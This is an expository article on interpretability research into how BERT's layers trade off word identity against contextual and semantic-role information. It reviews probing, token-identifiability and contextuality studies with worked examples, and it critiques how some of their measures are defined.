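# Word identity and semantic role across the layers of BERT

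## BERT's layers and the claim about them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text that researchers at Google introduced in 2018. It takes in a sentence and produces a list of several hundred numbers for each word, which other programs can use to answer questions, classify texts or pick out names. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) published the trained model and its code with their paper, *BERT*, so anyone could study how it worked. Two years later, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology*.

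BERT computes the numbers that represent each word in stages, called layers. According to a common account from research on BERT, these numbers first record which word it is and later record what the word does in its sentence, with the change happening around the middle of the network. Testing this account takes some care, because "which word", "what it does" and "record" can each mean several things.

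### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 items. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) pairs the sentence "the chef chopped the onion" with the absurd "the onion chopped the chef". If each word is a single token, each sentence fills seven positions, because BERT's input format adds a classification token at the front and a separator at the end.

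At layer 0, no information has yet passed between words. Each position is the sum of three vectors (lists of numbers) that BERT learned in training. The token embedding depends only on the vocabulary item, and the position embedding depends only on the place in the sequence. BERT can take two texts at once, and the segment embedding marks which one the token belongs to. "Onion" has the same token and segment embeddings in both sentences. Only its position embedding differs, because it is the sixth token in the first sentence and the third in the second.

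That exchange happens through attention, which BERT takes from the Transformer, the network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). An attention head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "onion", the head takes the dot product of the query of "onion" with the key of every token in the sequence, including "onion" itself. It divides the results by the square root of the key's length and applies a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The output for "onion" is the weighted sum of all the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and combines their outputs with another learned matrix.

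Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so from layer 1 onwards the first noun of the example can draw on the verb after it. This is impossible in GPT, an OpenAI model of the same period, because a token there cannot draw on tokens to its right.

A weighted sum takes no account of order, so BERT needs position embeddings. The two sentences about the chef and the onion contain exactly the same tokens. Without position embeddings, the vector for "onion" would be identical in both sentences at every layer, and no measurement could distinguish who is chopping from what is being chopped. Whatever BERT's vectors record about who did what to whom in this pair must therefore come from position, through attention.

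After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to their input. The output of each is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector, Sublayer is the attention or feed-forward computation, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. Adding x is called a residual connection. It carries the old vector forward, so information about the original word persists by default. That information may not survive, because a layer can add something that cancels part of the old vector, and many additions (24 by the top of a 12-layer BERT) can swamp what was there at the start.

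Devlin and colleagues describe two sizes of BERT. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (the learned numbers in its matrices), while BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. The vector for one token at one layer is its hidden vector. Layer 0 is the input, and layers 1 to 12 or 1 to 24 follow it. In the main training task, BERT uses the last layer's vectors to recover tokens that its trainers have hidden or altered. The two sizes can be compared by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 6 of BERT-base and layer 12 of BERT-large both have a relative depth of 0.5. Papers differ slightly in what they include at the input end. Papadimitriou and colleagues, for instance, also examine the token embedding without position and place it before layer 0.

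### Which word, and what it does

A token's identity is the vocabulary item at its position in the input. It depends only on the input, and "onion" has the same identity in both sentences.

Papadimitriou and colleagues use "grammatical role" to mean whether a noun is the subject or the object of its clause. "Onion" is the object in the first sentence and the subject in the second. Semantic role is the part a phrase plays in the event. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with "Mary pushed John", where Mary is the agent, labeled ARG0, and John, the one affected, is labeled ARG1. Likewise, the onion is ARG1 when the chef chops it and ARG0 when it chops the chef.

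In this pair, the grammatical and semantic roles change together, but they are different things. In "the onion was chopped by the chef", the onion is the grammatical subject but still ARG1. An experiment on subjects and objects is therefore only indirect evidence about semantic roles, though the two kinds of role nearly always coincide in plain active sentences with a verb like "chop". The term "contextual role" covers both where the difference does not matter.

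Much writing on BERT uses "semantic" more loosely, for anything about meaning in context, including word sense, topic, and the kind of thing a name refers to. "The chef chopped the onion" and "the minister chopped the budget" use two senses of "chopped", but both have an agent and a thing affected. Swapping the chef and the onion changes the roles but leaves the sense of "chopped" roughly unchanged. A hidden vector that varies from sentence to sentence therefore contains some information about the word's context, but not necessarily its semantic role.

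A further difficulty is that words often suggest their own roles. In a sentence about chopping, a chef is more likely than an onion to be the subject. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite experiments in English and Russian in which people successfully guessed which of two nouns was the subject without seeing the word order. They call a sentence prototypical when its nouns have the roles that the words alone would suggest. On prototypical sentences, a program that had only the token identity of "onion" could guess "object" and usually be right. The absurd sentence "the onion chopped the chef" helps expose the difficulty because the same guess is wrong there.

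### How to read a vector

The simplest way to compare two hidden vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. One can compute it at each layer for "onion" in the two sentences. Kawin Ethayarajh used comparisons of this kind in 2019 to measure how word representations vary with context. Cosine similarity can show that two vectors differ, but not in what respect. A value of 0.8 is also hard to interpret without knowing the value for two unrelated words.

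To find out what information a vector contains, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a label such as "subject" or "object" from the vector. They run sentences through BERT and train the probe on the resulting hidden vectors. They keep BERT's weights frozen because further training could change the vectors to fit the probe's task. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model f turns a sentence x into vectors f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps those vectors to a property z. High accuracy on sentences outside the probe's training set means that the property can be recovered from that layer.

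A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the hidden vector, A is a learned matrix with one row for each label, and b is a learned list of offsets. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus an offset. More elaborate probes add one or more intermediate layers and can use combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses. Researchers disagree about which is better. Those who favour linear probes want to know what information is easily accessible in a vector. Belinkov reports the opposing argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vector contains. A claim that role "becomes readable" is closer to a claim about accessibility.

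Semantic roles need a slightly different arrangement because a role holds between a phrase and a verb. The probe of Tenney, Xia and colleagues receives only the vectors for "chopped" and "the onion". If it correctly outputs ARG1 when those words alone would not determine the role, BERT's layers must have added information from the rest of the sentence to their vectors. This probe is nonlinear, with a learned step that pools the vectors of a phrase, followed by a two-layer classifier.

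Their score is F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the probe's labels that are correct) and recall (R, the share of the true labels that the probe finds) in the formula 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a probe marks 100 phrases as ARG1, 80 of them correctly, and the test set contains 160 true ARG1 phrases. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. The "micro-averaged" F1 used in this literature pools the counts for all labels before applying the formula, so common labels weigh more.

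*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks because a probe's high score could mean either that the vectors encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. A control task keeps the sentences and the set of labels but gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. If the real task is to assign one of 45 parts of speech, "onion" might get label 17. A probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

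Hewitt and Liang's figures come from ELMo, an earlier network with two contextual layers. A linear probe for parts of speech on the first layer reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one intermediate layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have relied much more on memorising words.

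Hewitt and Liang also found that the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but clearly more selective (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on its first. They suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may reflect easier access to word identity rather than better encoding of part of speech. The same doubt applies to accuracy curves across BERT's layers, and measuring selectivity does not entirely remove it. Control accuracy is a rough measure of how easily a probe can recover the word, so selectivity will rise whenever the word becomes harder to recover, even if the real task gets no easier.

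*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) describes two limits that apply to every probe. Failing to find a pattern with a probe does not prove that the pattern is absent, and finding one does not show how the model uses it. Belinkov makes the second point in terms of correlation and cause. A property can be recoverable from a layer without affecting BERT's predictions.

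### Three claims in one

The common account contains three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. Identity fades. Later hidden vectors carry less information about which token stood at that position. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, write of vectors that take up context while "partially forgetting the token identity". They studied Transformers that they had trained themselves, not the published BERT.

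2. Role becomes readable. A probe can recover what the token does in its sentence from later layers and cannot, or can only by guessing from the word, from earlier ones. The usual authority here is Tenney, Das and Pavlick.

3. The change is concentrated in the middle. Most of it falls within a few layers near relative depth 0.5, and is not spread evenly from bottom to top.

The third claim is the vaguest, and recent papers still repeat it in slightly different versions. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) places syntax in the early layers, semantics in the late layers and "a transition in the middle". *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) calls layer 8 of BERT-base, two thirds of the way up, the "critical transition zone". Both papers also describe a shift from syntax or structure to semantics, which is not the same as a shift from word identity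 to semantic role.

One of these claims can be true while the other is false. A layer might mix so much context into the vector for "onion" that the word becomes hard to recover, while it remains impossible to tell from the vector whether the onion was chopping or being chopped. Or role might become readable gradually over all 12 layers, with no special change in the middle. The first claim also depends on how we measure "lexical retention", meaning how much token identity a hidden vector still carries. Cosine similarity and a probe's accuracy measure different things, and one can fall sharply while the other hardly changes.

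People often combine the first two claims and say that role replaces identity, which is a stronger claim than that role is added to identity. A vector of 768 numbers has ample room for both, since picking out one item from 30,000 takes about 15 bits and a role label takes a few more. The residual connection also carries the old content forward unless something removes it. If role replaces identity, then at some late layer of "the onion chopped the chef" a probe on the vector for "onion" could recover that this token is doing the chopping but not which word it is, whereas it could recover both if role is added to identity.

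## How much of the input word survives in each layer

Lexical retention has no single agreed measure. Researchers have asked at least three different questions about the vector for "onion" at a given layer. Is it still close to the vector that went in at layer 0? Can a trained map recover the input from it? How strongly does the input token influence it, compared with the other tokens in the sentence? The answers can differ at the same layer. (Self-similarity, which compares a word's vectors across different sentences, is a separate matter again.)

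A hidden vector can stay close to its input vector even when nearest-neighbour lookup, which returns the most similar input vector, fails to recover the token. Suppose an input has two tokens, with input vectors A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0.6, 0.8). A few layers later, the hidden vector at A's position is (0.6, 0, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so cosine similarity is the dot product, which is 0.60 with A and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with B. The lookup therefore picks B, the wrong token.

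The hidden vector still contains the information about A. The layers have shrunk its first coordinate from 1 to 0.6 and put 0.8 in the third. A linear map that drops the third coordinate turns the hidden vector into (0.6, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with A and 0 with B. The same map must also work for B, and it does if B's hidden vector is still (0, 0.6, 0.8). The map then gives (0, 0.6, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with B and 0 with A. So a vector can move away from its own input, and even end up nearer to another token's, while a linear map can still recover its identity.

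### Closeness and recovery in BERT-base

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran both kinds of test on BERT-base. They used 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a collection of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases. The task was to identify which token in the example each hidden vector came from. The examples have 26 to 92 tokens, and random guessing would succeed about 1.7% of the time.

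The untrained version of the test is the lookup described above, which compares each hidden vector directly with the layer-0 vectors of its example. By this measure, BERT's vectors stay close to their inputs up to layer 4, and then the success rate falls roughly linearly.

The trained version first passes the hidden vector through a function g, trained to reconstruct the input vector, and then looks up the input nearest to the result. Brunner and colleagues trained a separate g for each layer. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for deciding when to stop and 15% for testing, and kept each sentence within one set. With a linear g, the lookup still found the right token 93% of the time at layer 12. A nonlinear g with an intermediate layer of 1,000 units did about equally well. So in most cases where the untrained lookup fails in the upper layers, the vector has moved but a simple map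 can undo the move, as in the three-number example.

These results use the angle between vectors to find the nearest one. With straight-line distance instead, the nonlinear map recovered only 82% of tokens at layer 11. Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT encodes most of a token's identity in the direction of its vector and little in its length. They repeated the main tests on two other text collections, one with much shorter sentences, and got similar curves.

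They also measured how much each layer changes a vector by looking up its nearest neighbour among the vectors of the layer just below. Even the untrained lookup does well, although it does somewhat worse on later layers than on earlier ones. The decline after layer 4 therefore seems to come from small changes that accumulate across layers, rather than from any one layer discarding the word.

In another experiment, they trained maps to recover the tokens one, two and three places to the left or right of a given position. Recovery was far worse than for the token itself, and it dropped with both distance and depth. If BERT were gradually overwriting "onion" with copies of the words around it, those words should become easier to recover in higher layers, not harder. The context that accumulates in the vector is therefore probably not mostly a record of nearby words. It could be something more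 abstract, such as a role, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Trying one layer's map on another layer

Each layer had its own map, so the 93% figure does not show whether layer 12 holds the word in the same form as layer 1. To test this, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map on one layer and applied it to all the others. If BERT kept a token's identity in the same directions throughout, a map trained on any layer should work on all the others.

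Each map worked better on layers below the one it was trained on than on layers above it. The layer 1 map's accuracy fell quickly on higher layers, and it recovered less than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The layer 12 map recovered 94% of tokens at layer 12, and its accuracy rose almost steadily on progressively earlier layers. The layer 6 map did well on the layers below it and worse on those above.

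The three-number example suggests an explanation. At layer 0, a map that leaves every vector unchanged is perfect, so training does not penalize it for using the third coordinate. That map fails at higher layers, where the third coordinate holds something else. The map that drops this coordinate works at layer 0 and at higher layers. Similarly, a map trained on layer 12 has to use directions that still carry identity after twelve layers of additions. Those directions probably carried identity at layer 1 too, since the residual connection passes the old vector upwards. A map trained on layer 1 can use every direction that works at layer 1, including many that later layers will fill with other content.

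Brunner and colleagues conclude only that the nature of token identity changes with depth and that patterns from later layers transfer well to earlier ones. If the explanation above is right, the change is mostly that the word can be read from fewer directions, and BERT does not encode it in a wholly new way.

Layer 12 is still unusual, as even the map from layer 11 does noticeably worse on it. Brunner and colleagues suspect the cause is next-sentence prediction, BERT's second training task, in which the model predicts whether one text follows another. This task uses only the last-layer vector of the classification token, so it does not directly constrain the last-layer vectors of ordinary words.

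To check, they tested versions of BERT trained further on two classification tasks that also rely on that one vector. Lookup across the last layer became much worse with straight-line distance but hardly changed with cosine. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, since masked-word training also puts special demands on the last layer.

### How much the input token contributes

Recoverability says little about what else is in the vector. A hidden vector could contain just enough of "onion" for a probe to find the word, with everything else coming from the rest of the sentence. Brunner and colleagues devised a measure called Hidden Token Attribution to estimate the proportions. It considers how far a hidden vector would move if one nudged each input vector slightly. If xᵢ is the input vector of token i, and eⱼ is the hidden vector at position j in some layer, the contribution of token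 i to eⱼ is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ is the table of derivatives of eⱼ with respect to xᵢ, the bars denote its overall size, and the sum runs over every token in the input. The contributions to any one hidden vector therefore add to 1. Suppose a layer computed the vector for "onion" as 0.3 times its own input, plus 0.5 times the input for "chopped", plus 0.2 times the input for "chef". "Onion" would contribute 30%, and "chopped" would contribute the most, at 50%. Unlike the fixed weights in this example, a real layer's attention weights depend on the input, so the derivatives describe only how the layer responds to small changes.

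At layer 0, each token's share is 100% by definition. The median share falls to 30.6% after layer 1, then declines steadily to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. By this measure, the largest change happens in the first layer, several layers before the untrained lookup begins to fail.

If influence were divided evenly in these examples, each token would contribute about 2%. So 10.7% is a small share of the total but more than five times what a typical other token contributes. The shares also depend on the length of the input. Brunner and colleagues found slightly higher shares in the collection of shorter sentences, where influence is divided among fewer tokens.

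They also counted how often another token contributes more to a hidden vector than the vector's own input token does. This never happens in the first three layers, but it happens for 18% of tokens at layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers.

At layer 12, another token has more influence than the original on the vector in 30% of cases, but the linear map fails to recover the original in only 7%. At least 23% of tokens must therefore be recoverable even though another token has more influence. This is likely because attention's value and output matrices can place content from other tokens in different directions from the token's own content, which the residual connection carries up. A linear map can then pick out the token's own content, even if it is a small part of the vector.

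From layer 4 onwards, a larger share of the input word generally survives for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs than for determiners, prepositions and conjunctions. The overall medians are therefore probably a little too low for words like "onion" and "chopped".

Most of the remaining influence comes from nearby tokens at every depth, though the share from distant tokens grows in the later layers. In one example about a business that does not fit a company's strategy, the vector for "fit" depends mainly on adjacent words in the early layers. In later layers it depends more on "strategy", its object, and on the other "fit" in the paired sentence. Such connections would help in working out who did what to whom, but a large derivative does not show that BERT has computed a role.

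Derivatives describe only the effect of small changes, so an experiment that replaces whole tokens is a useful comparison. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) used a BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In 500 reviews, they swapped a token for the vocabulary item with the most similar embedding, choosing the swaps that changed layer 0 least. Most of these swaps involved punctuation and numbers.

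The distance between the original and altered versions grew with depth, except at the last layer. This distance covers the hidden vectors of the whole text, so it can grow even while the token's share of the vector at its own position falls, as the token's effects can spread to other vectors.

### Picking the word out of thousands

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) used a harder test on 25 language models, including BERT-base and BERT-large, and found weaker evidence of retention. They trained one set of probes to predict a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("chop" for "chopped"), and another to predict its inflection, such as past tense or plural. An English word's lemma and inflection together usually determine its form, so the experiment in effect tests token identity in two parts.

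The English data contain 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 7,848 lemmas and only eight types of inflection. Training penalizes large weights in the linear probe, and the nonlinear probe has an intermediate layer of 64 units. When a model splits a word into several tokens, the probes use only the last one, which affects about 7% of words for BERT.

These are the accuracies that Li and Subramani report for the two BERT models:

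| Model, property and probe | Depth 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, lemma, linear | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| BERT-base, lemma, nonlinear | 90.6% | 88.8% | 80.8% | 71.9% | 62.9% |
| BERT-base, inflection, linear | 93.4% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| BERT-large, lemma, linear | 89.6% | 82.0% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 53.1% |
| BERT-large, lemma, nonlinear | 92.0% | 90.4% | 84.3% | 76.2% | 67.7% |
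| BERT-large, inflection, linear | 93.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 94.9% |

In both models, lemma accuracy falls from each of the five measured depths to the next. Inflection accuracy stays above 93% throughout and is slightly higher in the middle than at either end. The layers therefore lose lemma and inflection information at different rates.

The lemma curves also vary with the probe. In BERT-base, the linear probe's score falls by 8.5 percentage points in the first quarter of the network, but the nonlinear probe's score falls by only 1.8. Some of the lemma information that the linear probe misses is still in the vector, in a form that cannot be recovered by a weighted sum.

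Layer 0 is a useful baseline because no context has entered the vectors yet. The linear probe's 14% error rate there in BERT-base must therefore come from factors such as rare lemmas, split words, and the limits of the probe, rather than from a loss of word information within BERT. At the top of BERT-base, the linear probe keeps about 59% of its layer-0 accuracy and the nonlinear probe about 69%.

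Following Hewitt and Liang, Li and Subramani also ran control tasks that give each word form an arbitrary label. Averaged over models, lemma selectivity stays close to zero. At the five depths in BERT-base, it is between 0.09 and 0.13 for the linear probe and between 0.03 and 0.08 for the nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe names lemmas more accurately but is less selective. Li and Subramani take this to mean that some of its additional accuracy comes from memorisation, and that high lemma accuracy in the early layers mostly reflects surface correlations.

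Low selectivity is a reasonable objection to the claim that BERT organises words by lemma, for instance by giving "chop" and "chopped" something in common, but a much weaker objection to the claim that the vector still contains the word. Recognising a word form well enough to give it its control label is nearly the same task as naming its lemma, so accuracy on the two tasks is bound to be similar.

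The linear lemma probe's control accuracy on BERT-base (accuracy minus selectivity) falls from 76% at layer 0 to 41% at layer 12. This decline, which is similar to the one for real lemmas, confirms that word forms become harder to identify with a linear probe.

The same decline raises selectivity for inflection. With the linear probe on BERT-base, selectivity rises from 0.35 at layer 0 to 0.61 at layer 12. Accuracy on inflection rises by less than two points, so nearly all of the gain comes from the drop in control-task accuracy, from about 59% to 34%.

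Li and Subramani compared probes on the output of attention with probes on the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. Averaged across models, lemma accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. This fits the idea that the residual connection preserves the word while attention mainly brings in context.

They suggest that transformers give up lexical identity in exchange for compact representations that are useful for prediction. BERT shows little sign of this compactness. One measure is the number of principal components (the directions along which a set of vectors varies most) needed to account for a given share of the variation. For BERT-base, 90% of the variation takes 461 components at the first layer they list, 451 in the middle and 446 at the end, out of a possible 768. For 50% of the variation,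 the count falls more clearly, from 123 to 88. The variation becomes somewhat more concentrated, but not enough to force out the word's identity.

### Why 93% and 51% can both be right

At the last layer of BERT-base, a linear map recovers 93% of tokens in one study, and a linear probe identifies 51% of lemmas in the other. Both studies used the same published version of the model, which ignores capital letters. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

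Brunner and colleagues choose among the few dozen tokens of one example, whereas Li and Subramani choose among thousands of lemmas. This difference can matter a lot. Suppose the right answer has a 99.99% chance of scoring higher than any given rival, and that these comparisons are independent. It would then outscore all its rivals 99.5% of the time if there were 50 of them, but only 46% of the time if there were 7,847. Real comparisons are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the same slight blurring of a vector can have almost no effect on accuracy in one test and greatly reduce it in the other.

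Many of the lemmas are also rare, and the two methods treat rare words differently. The linear probe needs a separate set of weights for each lemma, which it can learn only from examples of that lemma. The data contain about seven occurrences per lemma on average, and far fewer for the rare ones. Li and Subramani find that rare lemmas account for most of the errors. The map g uses one set of weights for all tokens, so it can in principle recover a word absent from its training data, provided that BERT transforms that word's vector in the same way as other words' vectors.

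Li and Subramani acknowledge that the large number of lemmas could explain part of the gap between lemma and inflection. It cannot by itself explain the decline with depth, since the set of lemmas is the same at every layer. But with so many candidates, a modest loss of clarity will greatly reduce accuracy.

The other test is easier because the input vector that Brunner and colleagues try to recover includes the position embedding. No two tokens in an example share a position, so a map that recovered the position perfectly and nothing about the word would score 100%. Brunner and colleagues argue that BERT does not rely on position alone to keep track of tokens, citing a finding by Lin, Tan and Frank that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

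That argument has some force, but some of the information must survive. Pairs of similar sentences contain many words twice, and the input vectors of two copies of "strategy" differ only in position and segment. A map that reaches 93% on such pairs must often distinguish the copies. Approximate information about both position and word would be enough to identify most tokens.

So the share of the word itself that is linearly readable at layer 12 is probably between 51% and 93%. Both figures are far above chance, which is evidence against the idea that the upper layers have erased the word.

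Two smaller pieces of evidence come from comparing hidden vectors with the whole vocabulary rather than a short list of candidates, which would make the word easier to identify. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) describes an experiment that uses BERT's own output layer, a small classifier that turns last-layer vectors into vocabulary items, instead of a new probe. This classifier had never received vectors from the other hidden layers in training, but it still reconstructed the input from them "to some good extent". This agrees with the transfer test, in which the map from layer 12 worked well on the layers below.

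Conti and colleagues used a lookup that requires no training, listing the vocabulary items whose embeddings were closest to a hidden vector. They followed the word "ashamed" through one film review. From layer 0 to layer 9, the closest item to its hidden vector was "ashamed" itself, usually with "embarrassed" and "shame" close behind. At layer 10 "ashamed" dropped to second place, below the separator token, and at layers 11 and 12 it was no longer in the top five. At the last layer, the closest item for a large part of the review was "scenery".

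This result covers one word in one review, and the extra training on classifying reviews may well have changed the top layers. The test also measures only closeness, so "ashamed" could have remained recoverable at layers 11 and 12, as A does in the three-number example. A more decisive test would train a map from each layer of the original BERT to the token embedding without position, and score it against all 30,000 vocabulary items.

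## How far a word's vector changes with context

The lookup and the trained maps compare a hidden vector with the input at its own position. Another approach is to take one word in many sentences and measure how much its hidden vectors differ. The more the vector for "onion" at some layer varies from sentence to sentence, the more context has changed it. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, made this comparison at every layer of three models.

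### Three measures of context

Ethayarajh studied ELMo, OpenAI's GPT-2 and the cased version of BERT-base, which distinguishes capital letters. GPT-2 and BERT-base each have twelve layers. The sentences came from the 2012 to 2016 rounds of a SemEval competition in which programs rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. He chose them because the same words recur in different contexts. "Dog", for instance, appears both in a sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in one about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. He left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts.

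His first measure is self-similarity. If a word w occurs in n contexts, and v₁ to vₙ are its hidden vectors at layer ℓ, then

SelfSim_ℓ(w) = (1/(n² − n)) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ)

A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its vectors over all pairs of different occurrences. If "onion" occurs in three sentences, and the three pairs of vectors have cosines of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, its self-similarity is 0.6. A word whose vector is the same in every context has a self-similarity of 1.

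Intra-sentence similarity compares the different words of one sentence. If v₁ to vₙ are now the vectors of a sentence's n words, and s is their mean, then

IntraSim_ℓ = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(s, vᵢ)

Ethayarajh asked whether context makes the vectors of the words in a sentence converge. If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, the model may simply be blending each word with its neighbours. If both are low, the model gives each word a vector that suits the context but is still distinct from those of the other words in the sentence.

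The third measure, maximum explainable variance (MEV), asks how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's hidden vectors. Put the n vectors of a word side by side as the columns of a matrix, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be its singular values, from largest to smallest. These numbers describe how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions, and

MEV_ℓ(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Ethayarajh measures how far a word's vector changes with context by the share of variance in the word's vectors that their first principal component explains. A static embedding (a single vector for the word in every sentence) would be a perfect replacement for these vectors if the share were 1, and a very poor one if it were near 0.

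### Correcting for the similarity of unrelated words

A set of vectors is isotropic if the vectors point evenly in all directions, so that two chosen at random have an average cosine of 0. BERT's vectors are anisotropic, meaning they favour some directions, so even the vectors of unrelated words have a fairly high cosine. They are usually pictured as a narrow cone spreading out from the origin.

The meaning of a self-similarity score depends on the average cosine between random words. If a word's self-similarity is 0.95 but random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore estimated the average cosine of randomly sampled words at each layer and subtracted it from self-similarity. With a random-word baseline of 0.4, the self-similarity of 0.6 for "onion" becomes an adjusted value of 0.2.

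He used the same baseline for intra-sentence similarity. For MEV, he subtracted the share of variance that the first principal component explains in a random sample of words. He estimated the measures and the baselines from samples of 1,000 word representations.

Subtracting the baseline also lowers the maximum possible score. With a baseline of 0.4, a word whose vector never changed would have an adjusted self-similarity of 0.6. Adjusted values from layers with different baselines are therefore not strictly comparable.

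### What Ethayarajh found

Every layer was anisotropic except ELMo's input layer, which uses neither context nor position. Anisotropy generally increased with depth. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. These values are unadjusted because they are the baseline used for adjustment. BERT was less regular, with much higher anisotropy at layer 11 than at layer 12.

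Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. Ethayarajh reports no abrupt change in the middle layers of BERT and describes the fall as "almost monotonic" in a summary for the Stanford AI Lab. He infers that higher layers produce more context-specific vectors. Vectors of the same word were still more similar to each other, on average, than vectors of different words.

Some of this variation may have little to do with meaning, since a change of position alone makes the vectors for "onion" differ at layer 0. Differences in position, topic, word sense and semantic role can all lower self-similarity, so a fall in it does not show that the vectors encode semantic role.

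Stopwords such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the most context-specific words at every layer, even though they have few distinct senses. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vectors more than its number of meanings does, and that the models do not choose from a short list of vectors, one for each sense. This fits Brunner and colleagues' finding that determiners, prepositions and conjunctions generally keep a smaller share of their own input. Vectors could still group loosely by sense. For example, those for "chopped" could form one cluster for onions and another for budgets, with plenty of variation within each.

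The models differed most in intra-sentence similarity. In ELMo, words in the same sentence became more alike in higher layers. In BERT, they mostly became less alike, except at layer 12, but were still more alike than random words. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than random words. Ethayarajh takes the BERT result as a sign of subtle contextualisation, in which the sentence affects what each word means without making all its words mean the same thing.

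However, the baseline for intra-sentence similarity is too low. The baseline is an average over pairs of words, but intra-sentence similarity compares each word's vector with a mean that includes that vector. For n vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of c, intra-sentence similarity is √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n). Ten vectors at right angles to each other therefore score 0.32, even though their average pairwise cosine is 0.

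The error also changes with the baseline. If the average cosine between random words is 0.07, ten unrelated words score about 0.40, or 0.33 after adjustment. If the average cosine is 0.51, they score about 0.75, or 0.24 after adjustment. So the adjusted measure falls as anisotropy rises, even for unrelated words. Ethayarajh reports values above 0.20 in all but one layer of BERT, but these are not clearly higher than the values unrelated words would produce.

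### Does a fixed vector explain less than 5% of the variance?

Ethayarajh claims that a static embedding can explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden vectors at every layer of all three models. He says in a footnote that this figure is adjusted for anisotropy, so it is the share of variance explained for the word minus the share explained for a random sample of words. If the first component explains 45% of the variance for "onion" and 42% for the random sample, the adjusted figure is 3%, even though a single direction explains nearly half of the variance for "onion".

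He also writes that the raw share is below 5% at every layer of BERT and ELMo, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of MEV.

Suppose a word's n vectors all have length 1. Their Gram matrix G is the n × n matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the dot product of vⱼ and vₖ, which here equals their cosine. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal adds up to n, and so do the eigenvalues of G. Apart from possible zeros, these eigenvalues are the squared singular values in the formula for MEV, so MEV is the largest eigenvalue divided by n.

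The largest eigenvalue is at least xᵀGx for any list x of n numbers whose squares sum to 1. If every number in x is 1/√n, then xᵀGx is the sum of all the entries in G, divided by n. The diagonal contributes n to that sum. The other n² − n entries have an average of s, the raw self-similarity, so they contribute (n² − n)s. Dividing by n once more gives

MEV ≥ (n + (n² − n)s)/n² = s + (1 − s)/n

Because s is at most 1, the right-hand side is at least s, so the first component's share cannot be lower than the raw self-similarity. In the example with cosines of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the lower bound is 0.733 and the actual share is about 0.735.

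If the vectors have different lengths, a similar limit applies, but the average of the cosines gives longer vectors more weight. This probably makes little difference in BERT, because LayerNorm should keep the lengths fairly similar.

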